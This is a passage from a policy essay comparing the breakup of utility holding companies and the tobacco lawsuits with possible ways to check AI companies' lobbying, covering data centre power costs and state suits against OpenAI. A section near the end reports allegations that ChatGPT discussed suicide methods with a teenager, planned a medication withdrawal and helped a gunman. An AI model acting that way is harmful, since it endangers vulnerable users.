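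After Roosevelt signed the Act, Black turned the committee on opponents of the New Deal in general. From October, his staff and officials of the Federal Communications Commission read through seven months of telegrams to and from Washington without telling the senders. They read perhaps five million in all, including those of every member of Congress. Black had also asked for the tax returns of two congressmen who had led the fight against the death sentence. In March 1936 a court stopped the committee from taking more telegrams from a Chicago law firm, and even liberal commentators such as Walter Lippmann condemned it. The Warren forgeries had come to light without the mass search, because a congressman noticed a strange pattern in the messages.

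### Break-up, erosion and repeal

The Public Utility Holding Company Act gave the SEC the power to break up holding companies and approve their share issues. It banned utilities from lending to their parent companies and required the parents to provide services at cost. It also barred holding companies from giving money to candidates or parties and made them report their lobbying. This was the first federal registration of lobbyists, and Congress did not pass a general registration law until 1946.

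The companies brought 58 lawsuits against the Act. One of the companies, North American, consisted of more than 80 corporations, including railroads, coal mines and amusement parks. The SEC ordered it to sell everything except an electric company in Missouri, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1946. By 1950 the reorganisation of the industry was virtually complete. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 twenty years later. According to *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*, a page on the teaching site The Business Professor, companies sold about 12 billion dollars of assets by 1948, and the number of subsidiaries they controlled fell from 1,983 to 303.

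The Act weakened long before Congress repealed it. It exempted holding companies that operated mainly in one state, and more than 2,500 had received exemptions by 1970. GAO (1991), the auditing arm of Congress, found that the number of exempt electric holding companies had risen from 45 to 97 and that their non-utility subsidiaries had increased from 113 to 1,040. In the early 1980s the SEC unanimously recommended repeal, because it believed state regulation and other federal laws now largely duplicated the Act. By 1997, 15 registered systems remained and the SEC had 16 full-time professionals working on the Act, according to *Testimony of Isaac C. Hunt, Jr* (Hunt, 1997), given to a Senate committee.

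State regulators opposed repeal because they doubted that a commission could supervise a parent company half a continent away, which had been the problem in the 1920s. Congress repealed the Act anyway in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, effective February 2006. The replacement law gave federal and state regulators access to the companies' accounts. It kept none of the old restrictions on who could own a utility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (2006).

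The holding companies easily meet the first two tests for a dislodged lobby. They openly fought the death sentence clause, lost, and stayed broken up for decades. Their wider influence fell because the national groups that had organised the 1935 campaign no longer existed. But each local utility kept its monopoly, its engineers and its political allies in the state capital, so the lobby that survived was smaller and worked at state level.

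### Competitors created by law

The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 required utilities to buy electricity from small renewable plants and from factories that generated power along with steam, a requirement few people thought important at the time. Utilities had to pay their "avoided cost", the amount they would have spent to generate the same power or buy it elsewhere. Congress also exempted these producers from the 1935 Act, and in 1992 it extended the exemption to companies that sold power wholesale.

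The new producers could survive only if the market stayed open to competition, so they had a business reason to lobby against any return to the utilities' monopoly. Kahn, in *Deregulation* (1990), called such firms "vested interests in deregulation" and predicted that the survivors would not let the government withdraw its invitation to compete. At the time, the new producers owned about 4 per cent of American generating capacity but accounted for a third or more of planned additions. The Energy Information Administration's *The Changing Structure of the Electric Power Industry 2000* (2000) shows that producers other than utilities added 82 per cent of new capacity in 1998.

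Large industrial customers joined them because they wanted to buy cheap power directly. Kahn pointed out that the comparison with utility rates was distorted, because those regulated rates included the cost of expensive plants the utility had already built. A factory could save money by leaving even when the new supplier was no more efficient, and the old costs then fell on the customers who stayed.

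Some utilities also wanted to leave the existing system. In the 1980s regulators had refused to let them charge customers for part of what they had spent on new plants, and many no longer wanted to risk building more.

### Paying utilities for stranded costs

By July 2000, 24 states and the District of Columbia had decided to let customers choose their electricity supplier. States with high prices went first. California's average price was about 9 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1998, compared with a national average of 6.74 cents. Kentucky, where power was cheap, looked into competition and found no compelling reason to hurry.

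The utilities' main objection was stranded costs, past investments they could not recover under competition. If a nuclear plant has a regulated book value of $1 billion but would sell for only $400 million in an open market, the stranded cost is $600 million. Utilities argued that they had built such plants with regulators' approval. Critics replied that shareholders should bear the loss because they had earned a return for taking risks.

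California's 1996 law compensated the state's three big private utilities by letting them recover an estimated 28 billion dollars, mainly through a freeze that kept retail prices high while wholesale prices fell. Households got a 10 per cent price cut, which the state financed by issuing bonds. The legislature passed the law unanimously. The case fits Tullock's observation that losers will fight unless somebody compensates them, since the compensation turned likely opponents into supporters. In 1998 consumer groups put a measure on the ballot to cancel much of the payment. The utilities spent tens of millions of dollars against it, and nearly three-quarters of voters rejected it.

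San Diego's utility finished recovering its costs in 1999, which ended its price freeze, and in the summer of 2000 some customers' bills tripled. The other two utilities still had frozen retail prices when wholesale prices soared, so they had to sell power for less than they paid for it. One of them, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. California suspended customer choice that year, and most states that had not yet restructured kept their existing systems.

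Compensation did not end FirstEnergy's claims. Ohio's 1999 restructuring law allowed the utility to collect several billion dollars in transition charges, and twenty years later it sought more money.

### Public advocates and funded outsiders

A utility that wants higher prices has to file a rate case, a proceeding much like a trial in which it presents its costs to the state commission and other parties can question them. If no one opposes the utility, the commission hears only the utility's experts. Most states therefore have an official consumer advocate, an office of lawyers and economists who represent households. Many of these offices date from the late 1970s and early 1980s, when fuel and construction costs were pushing up bills. A small levy on utilities, which they pass on to customers, usually pays for the offices.

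Other schemes pay private groups. California's commission makes utilities reimburse the legal and expert costs of a consumer or environmental group that has made a "substantial contribution" to a decision. Utilities recover the money from their customers, so everyone who benefits from the group's work helps pay for it, which avoids Olson's free-rider problem. Idaho, Oregon, Wisconsin and several other states have similar schemes.

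The evidence that advocates lower rates is weaker than their supporters suggest. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller compared electricity cases across states in a 2014 article and found decisions somewhat more favourable to consumers where an advocate took part. But states that create advocates may already have regulators who lean towards consumers. Stephen Littlechild's 2009 study of Florida gives more direct evidence, attributing most of the value of rate reductions there over a quarter of a century to settlements that the state's Public Counsel negotiated. There is less evidence on reimbursing private groups, and many of the savings figures come from the groups themselves.

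These institutions are easy to defund or delay. Ohio's legislature cut its consumer advocate's budget by about half in 2011. In 1978 Congress authorised a federal office to help the public take part in electricity cases, but the federal energy regulator did not open it until 2021.

The Constitution also limits how far a state can help the outsiders. In the early 1980s California's commission ordered Pacific Gas and Electric to include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes four times a year. The order would have let the group appeal to millions of customers at almost no cost. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1986 because it forced the company to carry an opponent's speech.

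### Ohio's House Bill 6

In 2019 FirstEnergy paid to get House Bill 6 passed in Ohio, even though the state had a consumer advocate, a utilities commission and retail competition. The law added a charge to every electricity bill in Ohio, which would have raised about $150 million a year for two nuclear plants owned by a FirstEnergy subsidiary. The law also subsidised two old coal plants and cut the state's renewable energy targets.

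FirstEnergy and its subsidiary had paid about 60 million dollars to Generation Now, a non-profit that did not have to name its donors. Larry Householder, a state legislator, secretly controlled it. He used the money to elect allies who made him speaker of the House, to promote the bill and then to sabotage a petition for a referendum that could have overturned it. The company also admitted paying 4.3 million dollars to a consultant shortly before he became chairman of the state utilities commission.

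Federal agents arrested Householder in July 2020. FirstEnergy paid a $230 million penalty under a deferred prosecution agreement. A jury convicted Householder in 2023, a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in May 2025. Federal prosecutors charged two former FirstEnergy executives in January 2025, and both pleaded not guilty. The legislature repealed the nuclear subsidies in 2021 but kept the coal plant subsidies until 2025.

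The case shows how easily a lobby can avoid the venue where its opponents are strong. The consumer advocate could cross-examine FirstEnergy's witnesses before the commission, but House Bill 6 went through the legislature, where the advocate could only testify. The 1935 ban on political contributions by holding companies had ended when the Act was repealed, though it probably would not have stopped people who were already breaking the law.

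Partly in response, Colorado, Connecticut and Maine passed laws in 2023 that forbid utilities from charging customers for lobbying and most trade association dues. It was absurd to charge customers for campaigns to raise their own bills, but utilities can still lobby with their profits, which also come from customers. Enforcement depends on honest accounting, and federal auditors found in 2022 that FirstEnergy had wrongly booked some of its House Bill 6 spending as ordinary utility costs.

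### Who pays for data centre power

AI companies and their cloud providers now take part in these proceedings as very large customers. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $900 million a year and peak demand of 9,000 megawatts, so its yearly fixed cost is $100,000 per megawatt of peak demand. A data centre then asks for another 1,000 megawatts.

If that requires new plants and lines costing 200 million dollars a year, and the utility spreads the total evenly, each megawatt costs 110,000 dollars a year. The data centre pays 110 million and the older customers pay 90 million more than before. If the data centre uses only half of what it asked for, the older customers pay 142 million more. But if the utility had spare capacity and needed new equipment costing only 20 million a year, the older customers would save 72 million.

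Both sides can therefore cite real evidence. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that growing demand had tended to lower average prices in recent years. But the independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington DC, attributed 9.3 billion dollars of the cost of a 2024 auction for future generating capacity, or 63 per cent of the total, to data centres. Part of that cost came from demand that was only forecast.

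Ohio's commission ruled in July 2025 that new data centres served by AEP Ohio must pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 per cent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. The consumer advocate supported the requirement, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft backed a milder proposal. Virginia's regulators approved similar minimum payments that November.

These are the clearest cases so far of a public body imposing binding costs on large AI and cloud companies against their wishes. This was possible because a commission already existed, a funded opponent already had a place in its proceedings, and the harm was measurable in dollars. Congress has likewise been readier to act on electricity costs than on AI itself. On 15 September 2026 the House was about to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bipartisan bill to shield residents from data centre costs, but *AI regulation stalls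 in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. Communities have also fought data centres at the ballot box.

### What the same tools would require for AI

An inquiry like the one of 1928 would need little new legislation. The FTC can order companies to file detailed reports even when it suspects no offence. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A year later its staff described deals in which cloud companies invested in AI developers, which spent much of the money on the investors' own services. But that report covered only one kind of deal, and the FTC is unlikely to go further while the White House opposes regulation. President Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025. The new Democratic majorities in Congress could start an inquiry, but to match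 the original it would have to continue through several elections.

Such an inquiry should probably ask for the companies' own papers, especially their internal estimates of what proposed rules would cost, and compare them with what their lobbyists told Congress. It should also look for forged support. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that broadband companies had funded a campaign that sent regulators 8.5 million fake comments on internet rules. Language models make such campaigns cheaper and can word each message differently, so a congressman could no longer spot the forgeries as easily as Driscoll did. Black's excesses are also a warning, because AI companies hold vast numbers of private conversations that a careless subpoena could expose.

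In *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court held that the Constitution bars the government from restricting what a corporation spends on elections independently of candidates. Congress can still ban direct corporate gifts to federal candidates and require disclosure. Federal law also bars federal contractors from contributing to super PACs, but the ban does not cover contractors' executives and investors, who give heavily.

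States cannot apply to AI firms the rule that bars utilities from charging customers for lobbying, because that rule works only where the government sets prices. The nearest federal equivalent disallows lobbying costs in contracts that reimburse a supplier's expenses, but it does not cover software sold at a fixed price. A law that made an AI licence conditional on political silence would very likely fail in court.

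Structural separation would forbid any company from owning both a large cloud business and a frontier model developer. Google would have to split, and Amazon and Microsoft would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. The 1935 Act used a fairly plain test of whether power lines connected or could connect. AI has no comparable boundary. A separated Google might also run its models less efficiently. More importantly, the 1935 break-up returned each utility to a state commission that already controlled its prices. Breaking up AI companies would create smaller companies, each with its own lobbyists, and there would still be no federal regulator with authority over their models.

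A paid public advocate looks more promising and would cost little. A levy of 0.01 per cent on a developer with 20 billion dollars in annual revenue would raise 2 million dollars a year, about what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in one quarter of 2026. It would be harder to give the advocate a proceeding to take part in. Utility advocates are effective because a company must ask permission, file evidence and answer questions before it can raise prices. No American agency makes an AI developer do that before releasing a model. The advocate would also lack a simple measure like the monthly bill, and people who fear catastrophic accidents would want it to argue for different things than people who fear discrimination in hiring.

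The European Union already pays organisations representing consumers, workers and environmental groups to help write technical standards, including those that will define compliance with the AI Act. Their experts sit on the same committees as the companies' engineers, though the companies can afford to send many more people.

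## Lawsuits and forced disclosure: tobacco

States can sue an industry that nobody regulates, whereas a consumer advocate needs a regulator that holds proceedings. In the 1990s American states sued the cigarette makers, which had beaten almost every opponent for forty years. In November 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years. Earlier deals with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota brought the total above $240 billion. The companies also agreed to limits on their lobbying and to close their main trade association.

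### Why smokers and Congress kept losing

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954. The companies answered that smokers knew the risk and chose to take it, a defence known as assumption of risk. A 1965 law that put health warnings on every packet strengthened this defence. In *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009), Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, who oppose the industry, count the law as a long-term win for the companies, partly because it also barred states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising.

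Juries mostly agreed with the companies. *Federalism and the Politics of Tobacco* (Derthick 2001) reports five polls from 1997 in which 64 to 76 per cent of respondents mainly blamed smokers for their own illnesses. The companies' defence depended on denying that nicotine was addictive. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying association, that called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", since nobody can defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted.

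The companies also made cases too expensive to pursue. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds boasted in 1988 that the company won by making the other side spend all its money. That year a jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, but found her 80 per cent responsible for her illness. An appeals court overturned the award, and the family dropped the case in 1992.

Congress did little more. Derthick attributes its reluctance to differences between states. North Carolina and Kentucky depended on tobacco while Utah disliked it, so it was easiest to leave the matter to each state. When Congress did act, the companies often got something in return. The 1970 ban on broadcast advertising also ended the free anti-smoking messages that stations had to carry alongside the advertisements. Glantz and colleagues think those messages affected consumers more than the advertisements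 did. The main exception was the ban on smoking on airline flights, which Congress passed in the late 1980s against fierce opposition from the industry.

### A plaintiff that never smoked

In 1994 a private lawyer suggested to Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, a way around assumption of risk, the defence that smokers had knowingly accepted the dangers of smoking. The state had not accepted those dangers, but it paid for poor smokers' treatment through Medicaid, a health programme that the states and the federal government fund jointly. Moore therefore sued the tobacco companies for the state's own costs.

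A state could estimate these costs without identifying a single sick smoker. If $s$ is the share of patients who smoke and $r$ is the ratio of a smoker's average medical costs to a non-smoker's, the share of all costs due to smoking is

$$\frac{s(r-1)}{1+s(r-1)}.$$

If 30 per cent of patients smoke and each smoker costs 40 per cent more to treat than a non-smoker, smoking accounts for $0.12/1.12$, or about 11 per cent, of the bill. A state spending $1 billion a year on smokers and non-smokers together could claim about $107 million for each year.

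Moore could sue without his government's permission. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and most attorneys general have broad authority to sue in the public interest. Mississippi's governor, Kirk Fordice, sued to stop the case, arguing that the Medicaid office was under his authority, but the state's supreme court rejected his challenge. Being attorney general was also a recognised route to becoming governor or senator, which gave ambitious attorneys general a reason to take on an unpopular industry.

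Attorneys general also didn't have to ask legislatures for money, because private lawyers prepared the cases for contingency fees, a share of whatever the state won. The lawyers paid the costs out of profits from earlier asbestos suits. Suppose a smoker's case costs $2 million to prepare and has a one in ten chance of winning $1 million, of which the lawyer keeps a third. The expected fee is about $33,000, far less than the cost. A state's case might cost $10 million and have the same odds of winning $3 billion. Even if the lawyer keeps only 10 per cent, the expected fee is $30 million, three times the cost.

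### Choosing the court and changing the law

Moore's partner, the lawyer Richard Scruggs, commissioned a poll in four Mississippi counties, which showed that a jury would probably side with the companies. He had the pollster remove everyone who disliked lawsuits in general and got the same result. So he and Moore filed in a chancery court, where a judge decides without a jury.

The judge refused to move the case to an ordinary court. In spring 1997 he ruled that the companies could not argue that cigarette taxes and smokers' early deaths had saved the state money, which left them with little defence. In July they settled for $3.6 billion.

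In April 1994 Florida's legislature abolished assumption of risk and similar defences in suits by the state to recover Medicaid costs, and let the state prove its case with statistics. Plaintiffs' lawyers had drafted the text. A legislator attached it to an obscure bill in the last week of the session, and it passed without debate. The governor then ordered the state to use it only against tobacco companies and sellers of illegal drugs. Florida's supreme court upheld the law by four votes to three, and in August 1997 the companies settled for $11.3 billion.

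This is hard to defend as fair procedure. The legislature changed the rules for one kind of defendant after the conduct had taken place, and few members can have known what they were voting for. The industry's opponents used an obscure amendment, which is how industries usually get favours.

### Liggett and the internal documents

The cigarette makers had fought lawsuits together for decades. Liggett, the smallest of the five big companies, with about 2 per cent of the market, broke with the others. Its owner, Bennett LeBow, settled with five states in March 1996 and with 22 states a year later. In the second deal Liggett admitted that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive. It also promised the states a quarter of its pre-tax profits for 25 years and agreed to hand over documents, including records of the industry's joint legal strategy. The other companies went to court to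 keep those records secret.

LeBow was probably acting out of commercial interest. Paying a quarter of Liggett's small profits would cost far less than losing one large case, and he wanted to merge Liggett with a bigger company, which would find it more attractive without the lawsuits. Liggett left its industry's coalition because it was too weak to survive losing in court, whereas United Airlines had left its own because it was strong enough to gain from competition.

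Other documents had already leaked. A clerk at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson copied thousands of pages, and an anonymous sender mailed a set to Glantz. According to Multinational Monitor (1998), the articles that he and his colleagues published in July 1995 showed that the industry had known for 30 years that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused cancer. Brown & Williamson's top lawyer had written in a 1963 memo that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". In 1994, the chief executives of seven companies had sworn to a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, testified for Mississippi in 1995.

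Minnesota got the most documents through discovery because its attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, refused early offers and took the case to trial. The companies handed over tens of millions of pages and settled in May 1998, just before the jury was due to decide.

The documents changed public opinion less than campaigners had hoped. In July 1997, just after Mississippi's settlement, more than half of those polled still disagreed that companies should reimburse states for treating poor smokers. The documents were valuable because the states already had lawsuits in which to use them, and the companies had to fear a jury or judge who would read them and then set the damages.

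### Why the other states joined

Ten Democratic attorneys general sued before any Republican did, and the first Republican suit came more than two years after Mississippi's. By the end of May 1997, 31 states had followed Mississippi in suing. Each settlement made holding out more expensive for the remaining states, because the companies covered their payments by raising cigarette prices nationwide.

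Suppose Americans buy 25 billion packs of cigarettes a year, and one state's smokers buy 500 million of them. If the state wins $250 million a year and the companies pass on the full cost, the price rises by one cent a pack nationwide. The state's own smokers pay $5 million of the award, and smokers elsewhere pay the other $245 million. If the 49 other states each win the same sum and this state doesn't sue, its smokers pay $245 million a year and its treasury gets nothing. If all 50 states win, each gets back only what its own smokers pay. Every state therefore had a strong reason to sue, although the combined result was little more than a national cigarette tax.

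Six states, including Virginia, North Carolina and Kentucky, never sued but still signed the final settlement. No officeholder wanted to explain to voters why smokers in their own state were funding payments to other states.

### The bill that failed and the settlement that replaced it

The companies first tried to end all the suits at once. On 20 June 1997 they and the attorneys general agreed on a national plan that needed an act of Congress. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return, Congress would ban class actions against them, rule out punitive damages for past conduct and cap their yearly payouts.

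Senator John McCain's committee rewrote the plan to satisfy anti-smoking campaigners, who objected to protecting the companies from lawsuits. The new version would have cost the companies about $516 billion and given them much less protection, so in April 1998 they withdrew and began a large advertising campaign against it. In June, supporters won only 57 of the 60 Senate votes they needed to end debate. Only 28 per cent of people polled that spring wanted Congress to force a settlement on the companies.

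Lawyers for both sides then negotiated a smaller deal that did not need Congress's approval. The Master Settlement Agreement ended the state suits but did not protect the companies from suits by individuals, and it left out FDA regulation. The companies stopped advertising on billboards and public transport, stopped using cartoon characters in their marketing and paid for a foundation that ran anti-smoking campaigns.

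The attorneys general had their own reasons to compromise. A judge in Indiana had dismissed the state's case because its losses were "derivative and too remote" from the harm to smokers. Judges had also dismissed Idaho's case and thrown out Washington's Medicaid claim. A few states, such as Massachusetts and Maryland, had strong cases, but most of the 46 had weak cases or none.

When the 1997 settlement plan failed, some campaigners feared that they had wasted their best chance. *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry* (Givel and Glantz, 2004) compared the plan with what campaigners won by other means over the next six years, and found that they had gained most of what it offered, with FDA regulation the main exception. Givel and Glantz had both opposed the plan's limits on lawsuits, so the finding supported their own position.

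### The clauses aimed at the lobby

The *Master Settlement Agreement* dissolved the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research. The industry had used the last two to fund science that helped it dispute the dangers of smoking. The companies may not rebuild the Council in any form. They may form new trade associations, but an association's officers cannot work for a member company, its lawyers must be independent of the members, and it must keep the minutes of its board meetings for five years. State antitrust officials can inspect an association's records during its first seven years if they have reasonable cause to suspect a breach.

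The limits on lobbying were narrower. A company could not oppose certain state and local proposals, listed in an appendix, to keep tobacco from people under 18. It could still fight such a law in court, oppose taxes, and oppose any proposal that included even one measure not on the list. Company lobbyists had to certify in writing that they would not support or oppose legislation without the company's approval, which made it harder for the company to deny responsibility for their lobbying.

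A law containing these clauses would probably have violated the First Amendment, which protects the right to petition the government. But the companies could give up some of this right by contract, and they also promised not to challenge the settlement's constitutionality. A lawsuit can therefore lead to restrictions on lobbying that a legislature could not impose, if the defendant is eager enough to settle.

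The companies also had to publish the documents they had handed over in the state suits and keep them online until 2010. Researchers still use them to study how the industry influenced officials, but *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* notes that the companies withheld some key documents as privileged or confidential.

### Smoking rates and the states' money

The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36.4 per cent in 1997 to 8.8 per cent in 2017, according to Schlinger, a lawyer at the association of attorneys general. The settlement contributed by raising prices and ending most of the advertising that teenagers saw. But many states also raised cigarette taxes in those years, and some teenagers switched to e-cigarettes. Smoking had been falling long before the lawsuits. Derthick estimates that adult smoking fell by roughly half between the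 mid-1960s and early 1990s, and credits warnings, advertising bans and the more than 1,200 state tobacco laws in force by 1995.

States spent little of the money on preventing smoking. In the 2001 fiscal year they spent about 9 per cent of it, or $754 million, on prevention, while Illinois spent 72 per cent of its share on property tax relief. The payments shrink when companies sell fewer cigarettes, so a state loses income when its residents quit. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. The company warned that it might go bankrupt, and attorneys general from more than thirty states asked the courts to reduce the bond.

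The Chicago Sun-Times' *Tobacco Settlement Has Failed to Clear the Air* (2003) described the financial interests of the states and the industry as partly intertwined. Henry Waxman, the congressman whose subcommittee had questioned the chief executives in 1994, told the newspaper that the deal had "turned out to be a minor plus". *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* also links payments to weaker tobacco control, but this is only a correlation, and states that spend the money elsewhere may care less about smoking.

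### Shielding the signatories from competition

Derthick's first criticism is that the settlement turned the industry into a cartel. Each company's payments depend on how many cigarettes it sells, so they work like a tax that all the companies pass on to smokers. A new company that had not signed could have undercut the others by the full amount. The settlement therefore came with a model law, which the states passed. It required non-signatories to put a similar sum into escrow for every cigarette they sold, in case a state later sued them. States that failed to enforce such a law risked losing part of their settlement money.

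The companies thus got a version of the control over entry that Stigler described, from officials who were suing them. The escrow rule had a purpose, since cheap cigarettes from non-signatories would have undone the price rise. It did not fully protect the big companies, though. Discount brands still gained market share, and by 2003 the big companies were spending more on promotions to compete with them.

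The second criticism is that attorneys general and private lawyers made national policy without going through a legislature. Derthick argues that courts became "a medium for making a threat" and that the public had not demanded a new system of tobacco control. Humphrey and the Massachusetts attorney general, Scott Harshbarger, both ran for governor in 1998 on their records against the companies and lost.

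This is a serious objection to the Florida law and to the settlement terms, most of which no elected body voted on before the attorneys general signed. It is a weaker objection to the suits themselves. Legislatures and juries had for years relied on false statements by the companies, and legislators had failed to get the documents that proved the statements false.

### Whether the tobacco lobby was dislodged

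The federal government filed its own case against the tobacco companies in 1999, under a racketeering law written for organised crime. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in a 1,682-page opinion. She described 145 acts of racketeering and concluded that the fraud would probably continue. An appeals court upheld her ruling in 2009. An earlier appeal ruling had stopped the government from taking the companies' past profits, so Kessler mainly ordered them to publish corrections. The first corrections appeared in November 2017, after 11 years of appeals, according to *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts* (Rotman, Ballweg and Gray, 2022).

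Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009. Philip Morris, the largest company, supported the bill, while its main rivals opposed it. The law lets the FDA set standards for cigarettes and restrict advertising, but not ban cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero. The law also banned flavoured cigarettes except menthol, and gave the industry three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee.

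Glantz and colleagues argue that Philip Morris had planned for such a law for more than a decade. Strict limits on advertising and new products help the company that already has the most customers, and the government would take over some responsibility for warning smokers. These benefits explain the company's support, but they do not make the law a case of strong capture, because it also served the public by letting states and cities restrict cigarette advertising again.

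The industry still lobbies heavily. It had 236 registered federal lobbyists in 2023, 76 per cent of whom had worked in government (Matheny, Tegen and colleagues, 2023, *Combatting tobacco industry lobbyists in public health*). In the 2010s many states considered raising the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21. *Adoption of Tobacco 21*, a study of ten of these states, found that the industry openly opposed the change in New Jersey, Washington, Massachusetts and Connecticut, and used quieter influence in Utah, Virginia, Arkansas and Texas. The settlement did not obviously forbid these efforts, because it defined youth as anyone under 18. Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, decided in 2018 to stop opposing the higher age, and Congress adopted it nationally in 2019.

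The tobacco companies openly fought the state suits and lost, and the resulting restrictions have lasted far longer than a decade. They also lost more often on other matters, including taxes and smoke-free laws. The lobby therefore passes all three tests for being dislodged, though the third only narrowly. It survived, and the companies kept their profits because addicted customers paid for the settlement.

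### The suits against chatbot makers

Families began suing AI companies over chatbots in 2024. In the best-known case against OpenAI, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him. OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes one from October 2026, in which parents claim that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the medicine that kept her alive.

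In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more followed on 14 October, and all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia), according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). By contrast, Democrats led the suits against tobacco. Oregon sued in November, asking for at least $2 billion in damages (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026).

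The eight states use the same lawyers, and their complaints share long passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other users that its products were safe when they were not, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) traces the approach to the states' litigation against Meta over social media, which ended in a settlement that August. Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. OpenAI replies that it has strong protections for teenagers and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

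Some of the defences resemble the cigarette makers'. In the Raine case OpenAI argued that the boy had broken its terms of use. It has also invoked the First Amendment against a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University. The choice of court matters again. In the tobacco litigation the plaintiff, Mississippi, avoided a jury because it expected to lose. In the Florida case, Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling* describes the defendant, OpenAI, as trying to keep the suit away from a state jury. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September.

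Authors have won more money than families or states so far. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement penalized the company for how it got the books and did not restrict what it could build.

### What discovery has released

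The authors' suit against Meta made public internal messages in which employees worried about downloading pirated books. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI made public the founders' emails about turning a non-profit into a business. Neither set of documents contains much information about whether the products are dangerous. The states' complaints rely on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's own public statements, including its account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

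AI companies are unlikely to have a secret like the 1963 memo, because their chief executives already say in public that the technology could be catastrophic. A court would probably learn more from records showing which tests a company skipped before a release, what its staff objected to and who overruled them. Such records could show that a company told regulators one thing and its engineers another.

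A company can also reduce what discovery will find. Tobacco companies routed sensitive research through lawyers to claim privilege, and an AI company can do the same or write less down. Lawsuits also give a company a reason to stop publishing candid reports about a model's failures, because plaintiffs can quote them. Voluntary disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for a legal duty to report, which applies even when the report is embarrassing.

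Chat records are often the main evidence, and the company holds them. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 over a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. The province says one call to the police could have prevented the attack. OpenAI had refused to give the province the gunman's chat history (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has good reasons not to release private conversations whenever a government asks, but a judge can order their release and limit who sees them.

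### Whether a state could claim its own costs

A Medicaid claim like Mississippi's would be hard to make against an AI company. Smokers' illnesses cost a great deal, and decades of research had measured how much. If half of a state's patients used chatbots and cost 0.2 per cent more to treat than other patients, the formula would attribute about 0.1 per cent of the bill to chatbots, or $1 million in every $1 billion. No study could reliably tell an effect that small from zero, and chatbots may also save money by sending some people to a doctor sooner. The judge who thought Indiana's losses too remote would have more reason to think the same of losses from chatbots.

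States do not need this theory, though, because consumer protection laws usually let an attorney general seek a penalty for each violation without proving what it cost the state. If a law allows $5,000 per violation and a court counts each of 200,000 users who saw a false safety claim as a violation, the maximum penalty is $1 billion. States would also have an incentive to join, much as they did in the tobacco cases, because the company would pay each state out of revenue from all of them. Such coalitions can grow large, as when 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023.

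The settlement terms may matter more than the money. States could ask a lab to publish its safety tests, open its records to inspectors or stop funding groups that hide their donors. But OpenAI is valuable and growing, and it would not give up any right to lobby unless Florida's case and the others threatened it much more seriously. The suits also concern harm to individual users. A court can award damages for a catastrophe only after it has happened, and a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to prevent the largest accidents.

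### Limits on liability

AI companies have an interest in stopping such suits by law, as the cigarette makers tried to do in 1997. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill that would protect AI developers from some suits if they published details of how their models worked. In 2026 OpenAI supported, and Anthropic opposed, an Illinois bill that would shield developers of frontier models from liability for disasters, such as the deaths of a hundred people, if the developers had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

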